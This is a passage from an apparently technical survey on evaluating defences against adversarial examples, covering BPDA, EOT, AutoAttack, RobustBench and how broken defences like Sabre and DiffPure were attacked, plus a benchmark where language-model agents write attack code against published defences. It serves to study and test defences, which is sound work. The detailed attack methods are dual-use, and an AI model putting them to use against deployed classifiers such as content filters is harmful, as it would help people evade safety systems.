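PixelDefend, one such defence, uses a model of natural images to replace each input with a similar but more probable one. Its developers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and thought an attack through the whole process would be too difficult and take too much computation. BPDA avoids this problem by replacing the process with the identity function when computing gradients, which works because the purified image resembles the original. This attack reduced the accuracy to 9%.

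Athalye and colleagues describe a second way to avoid differentiating through a long computation, called reparameterisation. The attacker searches only among images that the purifier g would leave unchanged. She finds a differentiable function h for which g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, writes her image as x = h(z), and adjusts z. The purifier then has no effect, so she can compute the gradient without it.

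"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" reports attacks on Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest image that a generator network can produce. The generator could produce adversarial digits, and a perfect replacement step would have left them unchanged. The actual step was imperfect and changed them enough to spoil the attack. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) then succeeded on only 45% of the images. Part of the remaining 55% accuracy therefore came from errors in the replacement step, which are a poor basis for a claim of security.

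### When a gradient-free attack does better

An attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box one. If an attack that doesn't use the target's gradients beats one that does, the gradient attack is not working properly. Athalye and colleagues list this result as a warning sign of gradient masking.

A transfer attack is one way to make the comparison. The evaluator trains a substitute model without the suspicious component, runs PGD on the substitute, and tries the altered images on the defended model. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding reported such a test, and its results already contained evidence of masking. Images computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, whereas the paper's white-box attack left it at 80%.

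Other attacks query the defended model but use only its outputs. Square Attack, for instance, changes randomly placed squares in the image and keeps the changes that help. Athalye and colleagues also suggest sampling 100,000 or more random points within the budget where a gradient attack found no adversarial examples. If the sampling finds any, the gradient attack has failed. They are also suspicious when a one-step attack such as FGSM beats an iterative one, since the iterative attack has probably become stuck.

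If the gradient-free attack does worse, however, the evaluator has learned little. A transfer attack fails when the substitute and target models make different mistakes, and a random search may run out of queries before it finds an adversarial example. A defence can therefore mask its gradients and still pass the test.

### What survived at ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues studied the defences accepted at ICLR 2018 whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. The table gives accuracy under the attacks from that study. Three of the defences also came in versions with adversarial training, but the figures are for the versions without it.

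| Defence | What spoiled the gradient | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Non-differentiable step | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as compression | Non-differentiable and partly random steps | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Missing or incorrect gradients | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
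| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Long computation | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Long computation | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Nothing found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Nothing found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The two defences at the bottom both rely on adversarial training, and their developers' claims held up. The claim for the cascade variant was only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where ordinary adversarial training kept over 70%.

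The study covered nearly all the relevant papers from one conference, so it is better evidence of how common masking was at the time than a hand-picked set of broken defences would be. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in tests, but adds that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs and does not protect against kinds of change that were absent from the training. It also notes that the guarantees from randomised smoothing usually cover changes only up to a size below what people can notice.

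### An adaptive attack that stopped halfway

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in 2020. The developers had already tried adaptive attacks on these defences, but the attacks were typically incomplete.

One of the thirteen was ME-Net. It deletes a random selection of pixels from an image, fills the gaps by matrix estimation (a way of reconstructing a table of numbers from some of its entries), and classifies the result. This hinders an attacker because the reconstruction has no convenient gradient and each random deletion gives a different gradient. ME-Net's developers had used BPDA to deal with the reconstruction but had not properly dealt with the randomness.

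The full attack combines the two remedies. At each step, the attacker draws several random deletions and reconstructs the image for each. She computes the classifier's gradient at every reconstructed image, treating the reconstruction as the identity in the backward pass, and averages the gradients. She then uses the average to change the original image. The method was not new in 2020, since Athalye and colleagues had already combined BPDA and EOT against the random input transformations in the table above.

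Tramèr and colleagues report that no single attack strategy would have been enough for all thirteen defences, and conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### Sabre

The defence Sabre, which the leading security conference IEEE S&P accepted in 2024, shows how the remedies themselves can go wrong. Sabre filters an image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Its developers, Diallo and Patras, claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

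Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found several warning signs in the published results for Sabre. Its reported accuracy was 92.66% at an l-infinity budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image the same plain grey. On a set of spoken commands, its reported accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. PGD with 100 steps was also less effective than a single step of FGSM.

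Carlini then broke four successive releases of the code, each with a tiny change to the attack:

| Release | What spoiled the attack | Change | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | BPDA around a filter that already had a good gradient | Remove BPDA | 0% |
| Second | A rounding step with a slope of the wrong sign | Add BPDA | 0% |
| Third | A rounding step with a slope of zero | Skip the rounding during the attack | 0% |
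| Fourth | Steps that raised accuracy, for an unknown reason | Reverse the steps | 4% |

In the first release, BPDA weakened the attack because it replaced a correct gradient with a rough approximation. The developers said they had used it to make sure the code was differentiable. Without BPDA, the attack reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 5% after 7 steps and to 0% after 100.

The developers responded by adding a rounding step that their paper had not mentioned. To give this step a gradient, they wrote code that in effect returned the rounded value minus a small multiple of the original, so its slope was slightly negative wherever true rounding is flat. PGD uses only the sign of the slope, so each step moved away from the adversarial examples. On MNIST, where this release turned every pixel black or white, Carlini's attack succeeded on 21% of images. In a 2017 study, black-and-white rounding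 on its own had limited attacks to 13%, so the rest of Sabre made the defence weaker.

The third release rounded inputs to eight levels with no smoothing and appeared to have a robust accuracy of 90%. Carlini omitted the rounding while computing the attack and restored it for the final measurement. Athalye and colleagues had found that using an approximation in both the forward and backward passes often fails, but here the model without rounding was close enough to the original for the attack to work.

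In the fourth release, the developers removed all the rounding, although they had earlier called it a necessary part of the defence. Their own PGD attack now raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the attack's direction and reduced accuracy to 4%, well below the 10% that guessing would achieve. He offers no firm explanation for why the gradients pointed backwards.

The evidence is weaker for the second release, because Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 model himself with the published code. The developers also declined to check his adversarial examples for the fourth release. But they accepted that the first attack had worked.

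Sabre's developers disagreed with Carlini about what the evaluation had to include. They had understood "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and considered attacks designed for Sabre to be outside the paper's scope. They also said that gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model, although any attacker with gradients can choose to ignore them. They agreed that successful changes must exist in theory for the result at 0.5, but said that an attack might not find them. Accepting that such changes exist means giving up the claim of robustness, because robustness depends on the best possible attack, not just the attacks that were run.

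### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds some random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, ideally along with the adversarial change. The process is random and very long, and both properties can cause gradient masking.

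The DiffPure paper used adaptive attacks, which did more damage than standard ones. To rule out gradient masking, it also used the gradient-free Square Attack and concluded that the results "directly show DiffPure's insensitivity to gradient masking". The test cannot support this conclusion, because Square Attack compares the model's outputs before and after a change, and random noise makes those comparisons unreliable as well as the gradients. Square Attack's failure may only mean that it and the adaptive attacks were both weak.

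Later researchers looked for better ways to attack such defences. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) examined the existing tests and recommended a more reliable procedure. *DiffAttack* (2023) traced AutoAttack's failure against purification to unstable gradients, randomness and the memory needed to store so many steps. It computes the gradient one segment at a time and changes the loss to reward disturbing the purification itself as well as the final answer. *ADBM* (2024) went back to plain PGD, but with the full gradient and a large number of EOT samples and iterations. To save memory, it recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them. This takes a lot of computation, but *ADBM* argues that it is worth doing to avoid a false sense of security. Athalye and colleagues had pointed out that if two defences are equally robust, the one that takes ten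 times as long to attack is no more secure.

Even a correctly computed average gradient can mislead an attack on purification. Suppose brightening a pixel helps the attack against half the random purifications and darkening it helps against the other half, with slopes of equal size and opposite sign. The slopes average to zero, so an EOT attack, which follows the average, stalls. Wang, Fu and colleagues identified this problem in *DiffHammer* (2024) and got around it by concentrating on the most vulnerable purifications.

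They also object to testing each altered image only once, since a real attacker can submit the same image again. Suppose the defence misclassifies an altered image on 10% of its random draws. A single test has a 90% chance of counting the attack as a failure, but an attacker who submits the image 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. The 88% figure is the relevant one when a single success is enough, such as getting a banned picture past a filter. The rule of ten errors out of ten suits an attacker who needs her image to work every time.

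Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, went further and challenged the assumption behind purification, that the diffusion model pulls an altered image back towards natural ones. They argue mathematically that a gradient attack on the whole system in effect targets the diffusion model instead of the classifier, and makes the diffusion model produce adversarial images. They attribute the defence's earlier good results to inaccurate gradients and to testing only one random purification per image, and report that the defence collapses once both problems are corrected. According to Talluri, versions that take a majority vote over several purifications also collapse.

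*DiffBreak* also introduced an attack that spreads smooth, low-frequency changes over the image and limits them by how similar the result looks to the original, not by an l_p bound. *TARO* (2026) ran this attack on CIFAR-10 and measured 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure and for another purification defence. This shows that neither defence offers much protection in practice, but it does not refute a claim about l-infinity changes of at most 8/255, because the attack's changes can exceed that limit.

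*TARO* reports that its purification method remains substantially more robust to the same attack. It also reports that the method withstood altered images computed on DiffPure, but this test is easy because nobody had designed those images to fool *TARO*'s method. Given the cases of Sabre and DiffPure, developers' own tests of a defence are fairly weak evidence until someone with no stake in it has attacked it.

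### Can software adapt the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues said in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. A year later, the program described in the first section, which assembles an attack for each defence, automated part of the process, but it could only combine components that its developers had supplied. Language models can read a defence's code and write new attack code.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well they do this on published image-classifier defences. Carlini and colleagues narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 suitable defence papers with public code, but could get the code for only 46 to run, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. These 46 papers gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which use similar ideas but have code written to be easy to analyse.

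An agent, here a language model that can run code and revise it after seeing the results, receives a defence's source code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images to alter. It works through four tasks:

1. Run the defended classifier on an image.
2. Make that computation differentiable, for example with a stand-in.
3. Attack with a single FGSM step, to check that the gradient is useful.
4. Extend this to an iterative attack such as PGD.

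The attack counts as a success if it reduces accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy. In the July 2025 conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added newer results, which the table combines with the earlier ones:

| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
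| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Results on tidy code are therefore a poor predictor of performance on the code that researchers publish.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent failed on 40 of the 51 real defences, and 29 of those failures came before it had a gradient to work with. It got 31 defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. The single-step attack worked on 13 and the iterative attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for version 1 of TensorFlow, an old software library, because the models kept calling functions that it doesn't have. These are ordinary programming problems, and better programming should reduce them.

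Other failures came from gradient masking. In one case the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels. This met the requirement for a gradient but didn't help find adversarial examples. When gradient masking stopped the iterative attack but not the single-step one, the agent never found the right fix. The agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of one version of Sabre from 99.8% to 3.1% and that of another from 87.9% to 18.6%, but no agent made any real progress against a third.

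Even a perfect attacker could not reach a 100% success rate, because some defences in the collection are fairly robust. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training keeps slightly more than half of its clean accuracy under the strongest attacks described in the first section, so it would not count as broken. Published attacks on some of the defences might also have been in a model's training data. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, since giving the agent the attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

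The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the first version. The scores are from models released by mid-2025, and programming agents have become much more capable since, so 37% is probably a minimum for what such agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that attacks devised by AI agents outperformed more than 30 existing attacks on language models.

Agents suit this work because their successful attacks are easy to verify, but their failed attacks are as hard to interpret as anyone else's. An agent may report 90% robust accuracy after writing a meaningless gradient, the same kind of result that Sabre's developers produced. Someone still has to read the agent's code to detect the error.

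## How attack settings change the result

A suitable and correctly coded attack can still fail because of the settings the evaluator chooses. PGD needs a number of steps, a step size, a starting point and a loss function, and it sometimes needs a target class and a number of random samples. Carlini and colleagues warn that different settings can change an attack's success rate by an order of magnitude. Default values, which differ between libraries, are therefore a poor guide.

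### Steps and step size

L-infinity PGD can move a pixel from its starting value by at most the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Ten steps of 0.001 move a pixel by at most 0.010, which is less than a third of a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). The evaluator will report a robust accuracy at 8/255 although the attack never changed any pixel by more than 2.55/255.

An attack needs at least 32 steps of 0.001, all in the same direction, to reach the edge of this budget. An attack that starts from a random point may have to cross the whole allowed range, from 0.031 below the original value to 0.031 above it, which takes 63 steps.

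A step can also be too large. Suppose only one pixel matters, the classifier is wrong when that pixel is between 0.009 and 0.015 brighter than in the original image, and the attack loss is lowest at 0.012. With a step size of 0.02, PGD moves from 0 to 0.02, past the minimum. The gradient now points the other way, so the next step returns to 0. PGD keeps alternating between these two points, and the classifier is right at both. A single step of 0.01 would have found an adversarial example.

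Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks with steps of 1/255 to need fewer than 100 or 1,000 iterations for changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, though they mention a case that took a million. They think few realistic attackers could compute 100 iterations but not 1,000, so the threat model rarely justifies stopping early.

### Doubling the iterations

A simple test is to run the attack again with twice as many iterations. If the second run finds more adversarial examples, the first was too short. Plotting success against the number of iterations shows where the gains stop, as in this invented example:

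| Steps | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images misclassified | 22% | 38% | 49% | 52% | 52% |

Measured robust accuracy falls from 78% with 10 attack steps to 48% with 80. It is still 48% with 160 steps, so adding more would probably not lower it further if the other settings stay the same.

Those other settings may still be poorly chosen. In the one-pixel example, doubling the iterations makes no difference because PGD keeps jumping between the same two points. An attack on a model with a zero gradient also gives the same result after 10 steps as after 10,000. The evaluator should therefore repeat the test with several step sizes and plot the attack loss at every iteration for a few individual inputs. The loss should mostly fall. If it goes up and down, Carlini and colleagues suggest a smaller step.

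### Random starts

PGD follows the slope of the loss from its starting point, so it can get stuck at a local optimum where the classifier is still right, even though another start within the budget would have led to an error. When PGD is run from several random starts, the evaluator counts the image as broken if any of them succeeds. If each start independently has a 20% chance of finding an adversarial example for an image, a single start will miss it 80% of the time, but ten starts will all miss it only about 11% of the time.

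Carlini and colleagues report that starting from a random offset can reduce the change needed to fool a classifier by 10%, and that earlier work got good results with at least ten starts. They want the evaluator to try random starts at least once, though not necessarily in every run, and check that the result stays about the same. If it falls, the evaluator should add starts until it stops falling.

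### The loss function

The loss determines which direction PGD considers an improvement. Attacking the difference between the two highest logits avoids the vanishing gradients of the cross-entropy loss, as the previous section explained, but that difference still grows with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein introduced the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which does not depend on the scale. Written so that an attack minimises it, the loss is

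(logit of the true class − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Take three classes with logits of 5, 3 and 1, where the first is the true class, and then multiply all three by 100. The classifier makes the same decisions as before, but the losses behave differently:

| | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 500, 300, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy: gradient for the true class's logit | −0.13 | 0 (after rounding) |
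| Difference between the two highest logits | 2 | 200 |
| DLR loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the DLR loss either. But the formula needs a third logit, so it can't be used on a spam filter or malware detector with only two classes.

To test how the loss affects the result, the evaluator runs the attack with at least two losses. Croce and Hein did this on a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. The cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy to 79.7%, which would have made the network one of the most robust in the study. An attack with a version of the DLR loss lowered it to 41.2%. Almost every entry in the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made the cross-entropy attack much more effective.

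### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack searches for an input that lowers the true class's score relative to the others, while a targeted attack searches for one that raises the score of a particular wrong class. The untargeted attack is easier in theory because any wrong class counts as success, but it may move toward the class that looks closest at the start and fail to reach it within the budget, even when it could have reached another. Running a targeted attack for each of several wrong classes covers these cases.

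Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted attacks on 36 defended models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The targeted attack, which aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, gave a lower robust accuracy for 35 of the models. For the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy fell only from 46.0% to 44.3%, but for another defence it fell from 48.4% to 35.9%. Some of the gain may come from extra runs, because the targeted attack had nine per image and the untargeted one only five. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better, so an evaluator should try both.

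### Random samples

If a defence is random, the evaluator also has to choose how many draws to average at each step. In the previous section's example, one draw usually gave the wrong direction and 40 draws usually gave the right one. A single draw may be enough for a defence that is only slightly random, because some of the errors cancel out over PGD's many steps.

Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the randomness to one value. If the attack still fails, the evaluator has to look for a cause other than randomness. If it succeeds, she can restore the randomness gradually and watch the success rate fall. She can then double the number of draws to check whether she is averaging enough of them.

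### How AutoAttack chooses its own settings

Testing every setting in this way takes a lot of work, and an evaluator who wants a high robust accuracy has little reason to do it. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning. Its main component is Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD in which the user chooses only the number of iterations.

APGD begins with steps of twice the budget, which are large enough to cross the allowed region. At fixed checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step size. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

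- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and APGD did not halve the step there.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the best point found so far and continues from there. At a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and can fall to 8/255, 4/255 and so on. The early steps explore the region, and the later ones refine the best result. APGD also adds momentum, so each step partly continues the previous one.

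In the one-pixel example, only half of the jumps between 0 and 0.02 improve the loss, so an attack with these rules would halve its step size to 0.01. It would then return to 0.02, which is closer than 0 to the best value of 0.012, and step from there to 0.01, where the classifier is wrong.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, giving every attack 100 iterations and five starts. The table shows the average robust accuracy under APGD and under the version of PGD that most often did best:

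| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| Difference between the two highest logits | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| DLR | 50.5% | 48.5% |

Changing the loss made more difference than adapting the step size. The averages for PGD also come from a step size of a quarter of the budget, which an evaluator could not have known in advance would work well. APGD mostly did worse than PGD on models where an extreme step of twice the budget worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these models masked their gradients, so that an attack jumping around the region like a random search did better than one following the gradient.

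### Four attacks and more than 50 models

AutoAttack runs APGD twice, once with the cross-entropy loss and once with a targeted version of the DLR loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn. The targeted loss uses the four highest logits, so the model needs at least four classes. The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack that treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and looks for the nearest point on it. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

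The four attacks differ in kind because near-copies add little. Carlini and colleagues give the example of PGD and an older attack, the basic iterative method, which is nearly the same apart from PGD's random start. The benefit of variety is clear from four of the CIFAR-10 defences that Croce and Hein tested. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original paper |
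|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Neural level sets | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| A replacement for the usual training loss | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

Against ordinary adversarial training, all three gradient attacks gave nearly the same result. Against the other defences, at least one attack failed badly. The k-winners-take-all defence makes the network's output jump as the input changes, so FAB found no adversarial examples and the gradient-free Square Attack did best. APGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable attack, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best of the four, whereas each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some model.

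The whole study covered more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack lowered the published figure for all but one of the 49 models without randomness, and for eight of them the drop was more than 30 points. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one. That model's developers had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, which took far more computation than AutoAttack.

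Croce and Hein also tested six randomised models. For three, they averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw can undo the misclassification. Randomness had little influence on the other three, so they attacked one without averaging and reused the altered images on the other two. At a budget of 8/255, the results for the six models were between 5.9 and 37.7 points below the published ones. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

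### When training settings mask the gradients

An evaluator can choose reasonable settings for PGD and still get a misleading result because of the settings the developer used in training. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found this with TRADES, one of the most widely used forms of adversarial training, in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. TRADES trains a network to classify unaltered images correctly and to give similar outputs for an image and its altered version. The parameter β sets the weight of the second aim.

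Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. Some runs gave ordinary networks, while others gave networks that masked their gradients. These are the accuracies of one network of each kind, in per cent, with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Ordinary run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| PGD with 10 steps | 24.4 | 28.7 |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 23.9 | 19.2 |
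| Square Attack | 24.3 | 12.2 |
| AutoAttack | 20.3 | 10.4 |

A developer who relied on PGD would have picked the unstable network, which is better on the first two lines but only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Developers often save a copy of the network after each pass through the training data and keep the one that does best against PGD. This can favour copies that mask their gradients.

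Li and colleagues called a run unstable if accuracy under 10-step PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. They trained ten networks for each combination of settings and counted the unstable ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, which controls how much each update changes the weights, the results were:

| β | 128 images per update | 256 images per update | 512 images per update |
|---|---|---|---|
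| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A lower learning rate also helped. With β at 3 and 128 images per update, all ten runs were unstable at a rate of 0.05 and none at 0.01. Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where only one of six runs was unstable even with β at 1. These results are a reason to check each trained network, but they do not show that TRADES generally fails.

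The likely cause is that the network adapts to the attack used in training. In unstable runs, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on unaltered ones, so the attack was helping the network classify them. Because of such adaptation, Carlini and colleagues had warned in 2019 against testing a network only with the attack used to train it.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues monitored a measure of unfinished optimisation during training and, when it rose too high, added random noise to the images in the next ten updates. The average accuracy of the affected networks under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, the same as in ordinary runs.

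### RobustBench

Once one attack could test many models without tuning, researchers could compare defences on equal terms. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, describes a public leaderboard for such comparisons and a library of the tested models. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on each submitted network. The leaderboard shows the AutoAttack result but ranks models by their "best known" robust accuracy, which is lower if another attack has done better.

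The newest papers on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 date from 2024. According to RobustBench, these are the top five entries:

| Rank | Entry | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adversarial Robustness Limits, larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | Adversarial Robustness Limits, smaller network | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
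| 4 | Robust Principles | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | Better Diffusion Models | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |

The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues is in 79th place, at 44.04%. Much of the progress since then has come from larger networks and more training images, many of them synthetic. The network in first place used an additional 300 million images.

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model from the leaderboard: models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation each time they classify an input. They exclude these models because no standard attack evaluates them reliably, and they consider reliable results more important than covering every defence.

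### Standard suites and tailored attacks

Within these limits, AutoAttack's results have held up well for networks that rely on adversarial training alone. For eleven such networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, the developers had also run another attack that targets many wrong classes, and their combined results are at most 0.13 points below AutoAttack's.

The results are much less reliable when developers add a new component to a trained network. Three entries on the leaderboard do this to networks that have entries of their own, so it is possible to see what the component contributed:

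| Component | Original network, best known | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component seemed to make its network more robust under AutoAttack, but the network was less robust with the component than without it under a better attack. For MeanSparse, which simplifies the network's internal signals, the better attack was APGD with BPDA, the substitute gradient described in the previous section. For the neural ODE, it was a transfer attack from the original network.

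A developer can also tune a defence to a fixed suite of attacks, deliberately or by trying variants until one scores well. Suppose a network has two output classes for trucks, "truck" and "dummy truck", and the finished system reports both as "truck". The developer trains the network to put altered pictures of trucks in the dummy class. An attack that lowers the "truck" logit tends to move the picture into "dummy truck", so the system still gives the right answer. Some recent defences use dummy classes in this way, and AutoAttack overestimates their robustness. The evaluator can instead use a loss that compares the higher of the two truck logits with the highest logit of any other class.

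AutoAttack's standard settings are also unsuitable for several other kinds of model. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that AutoAttack failed against a simple randomised ensemble (a group of networks used at random). The software has a separate version for randomised models, but when it detects such a model, it only prints a warning, which the paper describes as easy to miss. If a classifier can refuse inputs, AutoAttack's losses do nothing to avoid refusal. If a model adapts to the inputs it receives, the attack may compute gradients on a model that has changed by the time the altered input arrives.

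The maintainers of RobustBench agree that a fixed suite can fail, and regard AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. They argue for a standard suite because adaptive attacks take a lot of time and differ from one defence to the next, so they can't provide a uniform comparison of more than a hundred models. AutoAttack warns users when a model appears to break the leaderboard's restrictions. It also warns them if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, since this suggests gradient masking.

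Croce and colleagues added the Square Attack warning because of the k-winners-take-all defence. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced the accuracy of a network with this defence from 18.5% to 7.4%. A tailored attack reduced the accuracy of another network with the same defence to 0.16%. But the warning does not detect every problem. The leaderboard marks AutoAttack's result for the neural ODE as potentially unreliable, but not its results for the two MeanSparse networks.

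Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently does better with a similar amount of computation. One candidate lets the change exceed the budget during the search and then brings it back within budget. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* reports that this attack had higher success rates than AutoAttack on 105 robust models and needed far less computation. A stronger suite would make the leaderboard's figures more accurate, but an evaluator would still have to change the loss for a network with dummy classes.

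## Automatic checks for failed attacks

A suite such as AutoAttack runs several attacks and reports the lowest accuracy, but it rarely shows why an attack failed. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) lists six ways a gradient attack can fail, with a test and a fix for each. Most of the tests use only the points and losses that the attack already produces.

### Six failures in one algorithm

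Nearly all gradient attacks follow the same steps:

1. Choose a starting point, such as the original input, a random point near it or a sample from another class.
2. Choose the model to attack. This is the target itself or, if the target has no usable gradients, a substitute.
3. Compute the gradient of the attack loss and take a step that should lower the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region, then repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times.
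5. Return the point on the whole path that fools the target with the lowest loss.

Each failure enters at a particular place:

| Failure | Where it enters | Indicator | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | Computing the gradient | Unavailable gradients: the gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA, or a loss that avoids the numerical problem |
| Stochastic gradients | Computing the gradient | Unstable predictions: the loss varies sharply very close to the input | Expectation over Transformation |
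| Implementation error | Returning the result | Silent success: the path contains an adversarial example, but the returned point is not one | Return the best point |
| Non-converging attack | Number or size of steps | Incomplete optimisation: the best loss is still falling at the end | More steps or another step size |
| Non-adaptive attack | Choosing the model | Transfer failure: the result fools the substitute but not the target | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
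| Unreachable misclassification | Choosing the loss | Unconstrained failure: the attack fails even without a perturbation budget | Another loss |

Researchers already knew four of these failures. Pintor and colleagues were the first to describe the implementation error and unreachable misclassification.

Shattered gradients can occur in models that have no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) trained ordinary networks on voting data and found that two of them had zero gradients under attack. The cause was numerical saturation, as in defensive distillation. A modified version of the DLR loss overcame it.

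### The two indicators with thresholds

Four of the indicators give a yes or no answer. The other two each measure a quantity and raise a warning if it reaches a limit.

To test for unstable predictions, the evaluator computes the loss L₀ at the input and the losses L₁ to Lₛ at s random points very close to it. The average relative difference is

V = min( (1/s) × [ |L₀ − L₁| / |L₀| + … + |L₀ − Lₛ| / |L₀| ], 1 )

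Pintor and colleagues use 100 points within an l2 distance of 0.001 of the input, which on a photograph changes each colour value by far less than one level. The indicator raises a warning if the average absolute difference in loss is more than 10% of the original loss. Suppose the loss is 0.8 at the input and 1.0, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 at four nearby points. The absolute differences average 0.2, which is 25% of 0.8, so the indicator raises a warning. The formula divides by the original loss, so an input whose loss is close to zero could trigger a warning even if the model is smooth.

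To test for incomplete optimisation, the evaluator records the lowest loss found so far after every step. This best loss can only fall or stay level. The indicator compares its fall over the last k steps with its fall over the whole attack:

D = (best loss k steps before the end − best loss at the end) / (best loss at the start − best loss at the end)

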